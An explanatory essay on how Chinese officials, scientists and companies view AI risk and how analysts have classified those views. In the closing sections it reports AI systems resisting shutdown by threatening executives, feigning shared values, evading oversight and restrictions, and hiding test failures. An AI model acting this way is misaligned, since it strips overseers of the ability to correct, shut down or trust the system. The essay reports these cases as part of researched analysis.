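# How Chinese elite and public views on AI risk have been classified

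## Who is being classified, and what counts as AI risk

Chinese officials, scientists, company heads and ordinary citizens disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what the dangers are. Journalists, think tanks and scholars have tried to sort their views into types, such as the fear that AI will escape human control or the fear that China will fall behind the United States. Much of this sorting happens outside China, and much of the interest in it comes from the practical question of whether China would ever join an effort to slow AI down.

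### Why outsiders classify Chinese views

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the American company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow how fast they improve their models. In the first of three steps, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with some way of checking compliance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic holds that a meaningful pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped.

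In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument that people in the field often repeat: America must slow AI development before it builds something it cannot control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson adds that many people who make this argument first admit that they are not China experts. The podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China*, from The Cognitive Revolution, calls this the "but China" endpoint and includes a guess that about half of all AI policy arguments in America end there.

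The claim that "China won't slow down" conflates what Chinese leaders believe about the danger with what they would agree to do about it. A leader could fear runaway AI and still refuse a slowdown that seemed to lock in an American lead. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". The ministry objected to the terms without estimating how dangerous AI is. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, interprets the response to mean that China takes the risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

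Most commentary is blunter. In October 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk described two claims that its writer keeps hearing. One is that "China is intrinsically less concerned about AI risk", with a techno-optimist public and a Party that regards talk of doom as Western paranoia or a plot to hold the country back. The other is that "China is now safety-pilled", slang for having been won over to AI safety. People repeat the second claim once or twice a year, when Xi Jinping gives a speech about controlling AI or China launches an international initiative.

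The writer finds some evidence for each claim but thinks both overlook the main practical obstacle, which is a lack of funding. Chinese law puts charities under Party leadership and makes foreign funding hard to bring in, so hardly anyone can earn a living from independent safety work. A graduate who worries about AI is still expected to find a "real" job. If that is right, the number of safety organisations an outsider counts reflects the effects of charity law at least as much as it reflects opinion.

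### Who counts as elite

"Elite" here means people with some influence on Chinese AI policy, and everyone else is the public. The Politburo, the 24 most senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party, is at the top of this elite. The newsletter AI Safety in China treats the Politburo's study sessions as important signals of priority. The Politburo held a session on AI in 2018 and did not hold another until April 2025. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) asked Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, what these officials privately understand about the technology. Sheehan replied that "we don't really know", and outsiders can only look at whom the leaders listen to.

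Below the Politburo, Party and state overlap. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy as of mid-2026, Sheehan places real political power with the Party, which directs ministries through its own commissions and internal committees. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for example, regulates the internet but is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The CAC has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules. It used to concentrate on politically sensitive content, but in the past two years or so it has also taken up cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

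Other bodies focus on AI as a source of economic growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, coordinates AI policy across ministries. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it publicly. The NDRC also leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises the leadership on where the technology is heading and funds large national projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does much of the technical testing. The foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy.

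The last two official actors are security bodies. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party and answers to its Central Military Commission, outside the ministries' civilian chain of command.

These bodies want different things, and "Beijing's view" can be the result of a dispute between them. In the interview with Colville, Sheehan recalled that the CAC greatly weakened its 2023 rules on generative AI between the draft and the final text, after officials concerned about the economy objected that China could not sacrifice its whole AI industry to censorship.

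Scientists have more of a voice in China's AI debate than an American reader might expect. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observed that executives often dominate the debate in the United States, whereas in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders have less appetite, and less room, for shaping public argument. Three names recur: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist; Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory and led the Politburo's 2018 study session; and Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy who has chaired an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology.

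The large state-backed laboratories, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both build models and do safety research. In February 2025 several such institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's nearest counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits its creation to an internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs in China. The most important companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and ByteDance.

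Some people are hard to classify as either elite or public. Contributors to Chinese technology outlets such as AI Era and Synced hold no office, yet AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* suggests that they may have significant influence over policymakers and key staff at AI companies. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, is even harder to classify. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that a post on Liu's personal blog went viral in September 2026 and drew sympathetic coverage in prominent Chinese media. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked for its removal. One classifier could count the post as the view of a leading laboratory, and another as the view of a worried citizen.

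### Six dangers under one name

A Chinese official who calls AI risky may mean any of several dangers. Western safety debates focus mostly on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The analyst Kyle Chan (2026) found in *China is scared of AI* that this fear is not central to Chinese policymaking but is growing. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in July 2026, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing incidents in which American models had broken into other organisations' systems.

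Misuse is a different risk, in which the AI follows instructions from someone who wants to cause harm. Terrorists might use a model to design a biological weapon, or a hostile state might use one to attack a power grid. Chan reports that after Anthropic announced a model with much stronger hacking abilities in April 2026, the head of China's main security agency issued a rare warning that adversaries could use AI against critical infrastructure.

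According to Chan, Chinese policymakers are more concerned about political unrest for now. They do not want deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give forbidden answers about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, or a mass movement strong enough to threaten the Party. Job loss is partly an economic concern and partly one about social stability. It has also become a policy subject in its own right. *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official documents, lists an October 2026 State Council paper on adapting to AI while protecting employment.

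Economic waste, the possibility that China spends heavily on AI that never earns a return, gets less attention in the English-language literature. Sheehan told Colville in 2024 that there was a very good chance of a bubble in large models, and that many of the best Chinese start-ups could go bankrupt within a few years. Sheehan is an American analyst, so his remarks show that the worry existed but are weak evidence of which Chinese officials shared it.

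The remaining danger is falling behind a rival. Chinese policy advisers often invoke an old Party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Liu's blog post expresses the same fear more emotionally. He expects AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. He regards the race as destructive but stays in it because he is more afraid of Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI.

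Liu's case shows why the distinctions between "AI risks" matter, since fear of losing control is a reason to slow down, while fear of falling behind is a reason to hurry. Other risks overlap. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so an official could come to share the Western worry for domestic reasons. They count nearly thirty risks in a single official safety framework and regard how the Party ranks them as an open question.

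### Safety, security and the word anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes. In English, safety is about preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty machines, while security usually implies an opponent.

Senior Party leaders have for years used the sentence "Ensure that AI is anquan, reliable and controllable." Anquan can mean either "safe" or "secure". If it means "safe", the leaders are asking engineers to build systems that don't malfunction and that operators can stop. If it means "secure", they are asking that China not depend on technology that a foreign government can cut off or tamper with, and "controllable" means controllable by the Chinese state. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders meant "secure". A reader who saw only an English translation with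 "safe" might take the sentence as a sign of concern about runaway AI.

Context can narrow the meaning of anquan. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI anquan in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Sheehan inferred that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, because the clause came after food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on disasters and public emergencies, and the document dealt with online content elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that they meant loss of control specifically, and a later official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms instead.

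The China Media Project offers a less hopeful reading, based on a comparison of two texts. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, which some Western analysts took as evidence of shared concern about catastrophe. The following March, the CAC released standards, also in the name of anquan, that listed violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to those standards. This overlap is good evidence that the companies knew the political meaning of the word, but they may also have meant the technical one, since a company can test a model for both.

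Some translators keep both meanings of *anquan*, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does by translating it as "Safety/Security". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out of meetings between American and Chinese experts, who had been discussing AI and national security since 2019 and decided that they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other.

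Terms other than anquan can also mislead. According to Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, the usual Chinese rendering of "existential risk", shengcun fengxian, appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. A search for the phrase will therefore find little writing that originated in China, regardless of what people there believe. English translations can also suggest a concern about existential risk that the Chinese text doesn't express. Gittings found that the official English version of a 2023 government paper uses "existential issue" where the Chinese adjective means something closer to "actual".

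### What a useful typology needs

A typology is a classification that sorts cases into named kinds. *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) includes forming concepts and refining measurement among the uses of typologies in social science. A useful typology of Chinese views needs a stated axis, meaning the one question on which its categories differ. "Concerned or unconcerned" combines several questions, since a person may think loss of control is impossible, possible but distant, or close but less urgent than unemployment. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. A typology based on whether the risk is real would group the think tank with the worried, while one based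 on what the government should do first would group it with their opponents.

A classification also needs a rule for assigning people to categories, so that two analysts with the same evidence would classify them the same way. For example, Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Xi said AI must stay under human control during a visit to Washington in September 2026. An analyst who sorts leaders by their speeches will put Xi among those who fear loss of control, while one who sorts them by their governments' binding rules will put him among those who fear political unrest, because Sheehan and Singer found that control of sensitive content has been the core driver of China's rules. Either method is defensible if the analyst states which one they used. The rule should also specify whether it applies to a person, an institution or a country, since both claims reported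 by ChinaTalk treat "China" as if it had a single view.

Finally, a classification should acknowledge where its categories overlap. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab, which builds models and studies their safety, and also chairs the working group that drafts AI safety standards under the CAC. He could therefore be classified as a scientist, a developer or a regulator. Beliefs can overlap too. An official may fear both a popular uprising and losing control of AI. A classification can allow for this by putting one person in two categories and saying so. If it assigns each person to a single category without saying so, an official with both fears who is placed under "political control" is left out of the count of those who worry about losing control of AI, making that count too low.

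## How analysts have sorted the views of China's officials and experts

Between August 2024 and November 2026, a magazine, two think tanks and a writer on an AI safety forum each proposed a different way to divide China's elite over AI, and their results conflict. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental tasks), is an enthusiast in one scheme and a sceptic in another. The industry ministry is grouped with those favouring caution in 2024, but with those favouring speed in 2026. Opinion may have changed between those years, but the analysts also asked different questions and classified some people on very little evidence.

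### Danger against promise

In August 2024, The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* applied two labels from the Western debate to China. "Doomers" believe that AI, left unchecked, could destroy humanity, and they tend to want stricter regulation. "Accelerationists" stress AI's potential to benefit humanity. Someone can fit both definitions by expecting great benefits from AI while also thinking it could kill everyone. The definitions also combine a belief about danger with a preference about regulation.

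The Economist article argued that China had doomers too and that their influence was growing. It was responding to Western supporters of faster development, who often said that their Chinese rivals worked without strong safeguards, which implied that accelerationists ran Chinese policy unopposed. The doomers it named included Andrew Yao, who said in July 2024 that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, along with Xue Lan, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its accelerationists included Zhu and the science minister, Yin Hejun.

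The evidence that Xi Jinping sided with the doomers is weaker than the evidence that they existed. Xi's letter to Yao in June 2024 praised his work on AI, but a leader with no interest in existential risk might have sent the same letter, because Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A study guide for Party officials, which Xi reportedly edited, said China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". If "safety" there translates *anquan*, which can also mean "security", the sentence could be about security as much as accidents. Sheehan, writing in the same month, also found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, but thought it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

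Fifteen months later, Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, kept the accelerationist category but contrasted it with a much broader group of sceptics. Fu's accelerationists are advisers who expect AI to solve China's economic problems. The sceptics doubt at least part of this. Some think that provinces are duplicating each other's projects, some that large language models are overhyped, and some that AI will destroy jobs or fail to raise growth. Fu also counts people worried about social and safety risks, from data breaches to extinction, as sceptics.

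Fu sorts people by how much good they think AI will do China, using public statements mostly from Chinese media in 2025. Fu names about eighteen doubters, including economists, computer scientists, company heads and an official of the internet regulator, but only one optimistic expert, a bank economist. The article is therefore good evidence that a prominent person in China can doubt AI in public, but not of how common such doubt is. Fu calls scepticism about large language models the prevailing consensus, based on a survey of experts published in March 2023, but acknowledges in a note that the survey predates China's first AI chatbot and that some of the experts may have changed their minds.

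The sceptics also have little in common beyond their doubts. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, thinks it is wasteful for so many companies to build their own foundation models when developers could build applications on a few. Yao fears that the models could end human life. A government could satisfy Li by concentrating the work in fewer companies, but that would give Yao no reason to feel safer.

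### Control against speed

In September 2026 Lee, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, argued that people in China and the United States debate the pace of AI in different terms. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast AI should advance compared with the ability to test and secure it. Lee thinks the main tension in China is between control and speed, where control is the Party's command over information, data and social order, and speed includes adopting AI across the economy as well as building better models.

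Lee sorts agencies rather than individuals, along an axis from control to speed. The civilian intelligence service (MSS) and the internet regulator (CAC) are on the control side. The state economic planner (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) are on the speed side because they carry out the "AI+" plan, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A small community concerned with frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable systems, doesn't fit on the axis. Lee includes Shanghai AI Lab, some academics and, more loosely, the science ministry (MOST) in this community, and judges that the community has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

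Lee's best evidence is a signed essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, which included fabricated videos of senior leaders that could set off unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter data management and more domestic technology, but did not ask for slower development. The essay is solid evidence about the MSS, but for the other agencies Lee relies mostly on their assigned duties, and an agency that has to promote AI may still consider it dangerous. Lee admits that the classification is imperfect, since MIIT helped issue rules on labelling AI-generated content and the CAC supervises the body behind China's AI safety framework.

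*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 comparison of public statements, found a similar pattern. Government officials worried about "unhealthy" or "illegal" content, while an influential minority of scholars worried about existential risk. This supports Lee's decision to treat the frontier-risk community separately. However, the older comparison sorted people by occupation, so it could easily miss an official who shared the scholars' fears.

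*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also uses control as a category, with growth as its opposite. Lee divides institutions at one moment, while Singer and Sheehan describe a leadership whose priorities have moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are. They write that China put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 gave leaders new confidence, and they promised new AI laws while urging local governments to deploy the technology faster. A ministry could therefore seem to favor control one year and growth another without changing its basic beliefs about AI.

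### How powerful AI will become

In November 2026 Jacques Thibodeau, who writes on the forum LessWrong, sorted Chinese companies by how far they expect AI to advance. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) gives Thibodeau's impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will reach roughly human level (artificial general intelligence) but not that it will far exceed the best human minds (artificial superintelligence). Thibodeau suspects that this shapes how the companies think about risk. That is plausible, because someone who expects AI to stop near human level has less reason to fear that it will outwit the people in charge of it.

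There is good evidence that leading companies want AGI. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) "a very plain idea". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, considers general intelligence the only problem worth solving, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting described in ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading developer, also names AGI as its goal. Chorzempa admitted to being an outlier in taking Chinese firms' ambitions so seriously.

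Thibodeau's claim about superintelligence is harder to support because it depends on what companies have not said. Liang told investors that products would be trivial to make after "truly generalized and convincingly superior intelligence" arrived, which may describe something beyond AGI. ChinaTalk reported that a viral post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu was about how people might live alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Liang's phrase is ambiguous, and one employee does not speak for a company, but both examples are some evidence against the idea that superintelligence is missing from Chinese companies' thinking.

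The companies may believe in superintelligence but think it is far away. Chan distinguishes dangers partly by how near people think they are. On this account, Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but expect rapid progress to be a long way off because their computing power is limited. In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), engineers at Chinese laboratories similarly said that an existential threat seems distant because they trail the American laboratories by months or more. These engineers could become worried quite quickly if they caught up, whereas people who thought superintelligence impossible would first have to change their minds about what AI can do.

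Chinese and American researchers may disagree more about how to reach AGI than about the goal itself. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian contrasts an American view that software will rapidly improve itself with a Chinese view that human-level intelligence requires experience of the physical world. She also found that the meaning of the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, has shifted. In 2017 a reader could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI in official documents, but the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists it separately from general-purpose models. An analyst who counts how often officials mention AGI could therefore mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in belief, or miss a real change in belief.

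ChinaTalk has also staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether China is racing to build AGI, covering policymakers, laboratories and investors in turn. The debate sorts outsiders' interpretations of China rather than Chinese views, but it separates groups that the other schemes tend to merge. Qian says in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI should specify what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Thibodeau's scheme is fairly clear about whom it covers because it is explicitly about companies.

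### Classifications by Chinese authors

Chinese media also publish typologies of the AI debate, but the prominent ones describe Americans. In October 2026, NetEase's *人工智能该加速还是踩刹车？* ("Should AI speed up or hit the brakes?") divided the safety debate into six camps and listed Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the investor Marc Andreessen among its subjects. Fortune China's *人工智能辩论的五大思想流派* (2023) identified five schools of thought, including euphoric believers, profiteers and alarmists, from a debate among American executives and newspapers. Both typologies give Chinese readers terms for the debate without classifying Chinese ministries or scientists.

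The scheme with the clearest axes comes from Qi (2025), a Chinese scholar who teaches international relations at Peking University. His article *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism") classifies AI relations between countries by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. Military uses and critical infrastructure are high-risk, while most commercial uses are lower-risk. Technical faults are easy to identify, but long-term indirect effects are not. Combining the two criteria gives four kinds of relationship: regulation and prevention, joint development, competitive confrontation, and cautious isolation. Qi is sorting relationships, not opinions, but he also argues that countries and other actors judge the level of risk differently, which makes some of them keener to cooperate than others. Someone could build a typology of opinion on that argument, though Qi's article does not.

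In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation that included a distinction close to Thibodeau's. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"), a staff commentator spoke with Zeng Yi, the scientist The Economist classed as a doomer, and contrasted people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence. Thibodeau thinks that companies don't expect superintelligence, while the commentator described how people feel about it, so the two claims could both be true or both be false. Still, the conversation makes it hard to argue that the idea was unknown or forbidden in China ten months before Thibodeau wrote.

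Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, organizes its annual survey by topic rather than by camp. The survey covers policy, technical research, diplomacy, expert and public opinion, and company practice (Ng 2024, *AI Policy in China*). This arrangement makes it easier to see that a country can do a lot of safety research while its companies publish little about safety, but it doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

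### Zhu, Xue and Yao

The Economist classed Zhu Songchun as an accelerationist because he argued that AI development is as important as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era push for long-range nuclear weapons. Fu classed him as a sceptic because he called the AI field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Zhu complained that enthusiasm for large models had pushed foundational research aside. The two labels are compatible, since someone can strongly want AGI and still think most of the field is pursuing it the wrong way. Lee's scheme doesn't classify individuals, and putting Zhu on the side of speed would leave out his objection to large models. Thibodeau's scheme covers companies, though Zhu clearly believes in AGI. Qian's question about the route to AGI is closest to Zhu's argument.

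Xue Lan's case is different, because one of the placements is weak. The Economist counted Xue among those who think AI may threaten the human race, and other evidence supports this. ChinaTalk reports that Xue attended the Beijing dialogue of March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a statement on red lines for AI, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) says that Xue has voiced concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. Fu, however, included Xue among the sceptics for remarks made in 2021 about how hard it is for people to move between companies and universities. Those remarks predate ChatGPT and don't address whether AI is dangerous or overrated. Xue would fit Lee's frontier-risk community, and Thibodeau's scheme again does not apply.

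Analysts largely agree on Andrew Yao's views, though they group him with different people. The Economist calls him a doomer and Fu calls him a sceptic, but both are describing the same opinion. He also belongs in Lee's frontier-risk community. In 2024 he told audiences that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 he was still warning of existential risks, citing a model that sent threatening emails to executives to avoid being shut down. The MIRI report quotes his warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

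The schemes can therefore disagree even if none of the three has changed his mind. Following one person over many years helps show whether a scientist's views have changed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* does this for the computer scientist Huang Tiejun, tracing his thinking about advanced AI back to 2015. Such profiles take a lot of work and are hard to combine into a picture of the elite, but they can reveal a change that a single quotation would miss.

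### The ministries

The Economist and Lee both classify the economic planners as favoring speed, but they disagree about almost everyone else. In 2024 The Economist described MIIT as drawing attention to safety and telling researchers to test models for threats to humans, while Lee describes it as promoting adoption. Both descriptions are probably correct, because the ministry has long worked on both safety and adoption, and each analyst looked at only one. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, discuss an earlier white paper from CAICT, the ministry's research institute, that covered both the commercial uses of AI-generated content and its dangers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists CAICT among the members of China's AI safety association that evaluate systems for risk.

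The evidence for either classification of MOST is thin. The Economist described the ministry as favouring faster development and quoted an essay in which Yin Hejun called development the greatest source of security. But Yin also called for equal emphasis on development and governance in that essay. Lee placed MOST near the frontier-risk community because it jointly issued trial rules for reviewing the ethics of scientific research. Such rules cover much more than catastrophic AI risk, and a ministry can issue them without fearing loss of control. An older speech by a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, which Arcesati and Creemers also examine, focused on the productivity that would come from joining human and machine intelligence. MOST seems closer to The Economist's classification than to Lee's, though a few texts by its leaders are not enough to settle the question.

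The Economist's and Lee's accounts of the security agencies are harder to compare, because they do not describe the same group. The Economist wrote that most of China's "securocrats" saw falling behind America as a bigger risk than unsafe AI. That term could include soldiers, police and spies, and the article did not name the MSS. Lee put the MSS on the side of control. The essay by its minister, Chen, fits both descriptions, because he warned of threats to Party rule and also wanted China to build its own technology. Someone who expects foreign enemies to use AI against the Party has reason both to control it at home and to keep up with foreign rivals. Fu's scheme would class the MSS as a sceptic, because the ministry has warned that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion.

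The CAC is the clearest example of what a single label can leave out. Lee classes it under control, which fits its censorship work, but its safety framework also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an appendix to the 2025 edition put loss of control at the top of its list of principles and recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Mint quotes a warning from the same edition that AI might develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. Lee acknowledges the framework's newer concerns, but a reader who remembers only the two sides of Lee's axis will miss them.

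Official views may have changed as well. In a 2024 interview published by the China Media Project, Sheehan said that leaders used to treat AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion that they could leave to the CAC, but had come to see it as a question of national power. In November 2026 Thibodeau reported that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Comparing The Economist's classification of ministries with Lee's is a poor way to measure such changes because the two used different kinds of evidence. It would be better to compare the same kind of document from the same agency over time, and the CAC's framework is a good candidate because the agency updates it every year. Mint reports that the September 2026 edition described AI as increasingly able to deceive and to act on people's behalf.

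The table compares the schemes that have a reasonably clear axis. It includes Qi's, which does not classify opinions, because its axes are explicit.

| Scheme | Axis | Categories | Evidence | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, August 2024 | Whether AI threatens humanity, mixed with how strictly to regulate it | Doomers; accelerationists | Scientists' statements, Party documents, reported disputes between ministries | Senior Chinese scientists fear extinction, and some have access to leaders | Fear of unrest; people who see both danger and promise |
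| Fu, November 2025 | How much good AI will do China | Accelerationists; five kinds of sceptic | Public statements, mostly from 2025 | Doubts about waste, jobs and growth | How common the doubts are; the gulf between fear of waste and fear of extinction |
| Lee, September 2026 | Political control or rapid adoption | Control agencies; speed agencies; a separate frontier-risk community | A minister's essay and the agencies' duties | Why a government can regulate heavily without slowing down | Agencies with several jobs; individual opinions |
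| Thibodeau, November 2026 | How powerful companies expect AI to become | Expect AGI; expect superintelligence | Remarks by company leaders and a personal impression | Why a company might pursue AGI without much fear of it | Disagreement within companies; whether superintelligence seems impossible or just distant |
| Singer and Sheehan, July 2025 | The leadership's priority at a given time | Control; growth | The course of policy since 2017 | How priorities move with China's confidence | Disputes between agencies in the same period |
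| Chan, September 2026 | Which harm people fear, and how near it seems | Political and social harm now; runaway AI later | Regulations and companies' outlook | Why people who accept a risk may not act on it yet | The minority who think the danger is close |
| Qian, 2026 | The expected route to AGI | Experience of the physical world; self-improving software | Researchers' views and planning documents | Differences hidden by the shared term "AGI" | Whether people think AGI is dangerous |
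| Qi, 2025 | Level of risk, and how easily people can identify it | Four kinds of relationship between countries | Case studies, including military competition and language models | Why countries cooperate on some uses of AI and compete on others | What officials and scientists within a country believe |

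## Scientists and advisers who warn of losing control of AI

The people The Economist called doomers, and Lee placed in a frontier-risk community, are mostly senior academics, many at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They think AI could become capable enough to escape human control and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. They disagree about how it would happen, how soon, and whether to slow AI development or speed up safety work.

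### Why they expect control to fail

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Andrew Yao said researchers had suddenly discovered how to make "a new species" far more powerful than humans, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He said the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people using them (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

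A year later, Yao raised another concern, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will always return a sorted list. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large model, so its developers have to test it and hope that the tests cover what matters. If Yao's earlier warning about deceptive models is also right, developers can't trust those tests either, because a model that deceives people can also deceive its testers.

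The evidence for deception has grown since. Singer and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of models that pretended to share human values or got around oversight. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Chinese AI agents had also deceived users, evaded restrictions and hidden failures in tests. These reports support Yao's prediction about deception, but his statement that there is "absolutely no question" about elimination goes well beyond them, because hiding a failed task is very different from overpowering the people who set it.

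Zeng Yi argues that a superintelligence could threaten humans through indifference, even without deception or hostility. In a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he said that a superintelligence far beyond human level "will see humans as humans see ants". People seldom hate ants, but they build roads without considering them. In July 2023, Zeng had told the UN Security Council that humanity had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades.

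One could reply that ants did not design people, whereas developers have some say over what an AI system values. Zeng's later remarks are harder to answer. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. This argument puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes to build a superintelligence and doesn't depend on predicting what it would want.

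Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks people have already lost control of AI. He said in 2022 that researchers used to assume this would happen only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks, whose behavior even their designers find hard to control. Zhang also believes that a machine cannot become intelligent while obeying completely, because intelligence takes "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". If so, better engineering can improve the trade-off between intelligence and control but cannot remove it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which profiles Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards and so has some incentive to stress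 the danger.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, worries about AI because, he has said, it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people do. In a 2021 paper, he and six co-authors traced the risks of AGI to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". The profile's author finds much of the paper confused. Huang and his colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms (which improve candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection) as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but then call this extremely difficult and conclude that only a full emulation of the human brain would achieve it.

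The word "consciousness" is another obstacle for foreign readers. Zhang Bo uses it too, warning of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Readers who think machines can't have feelings might dismiss both men for this. The profile interprets them as meaning something closer to awareness of one's own situation, long-term goals and the ability to plan strategically, none of which obviously requires feelings.

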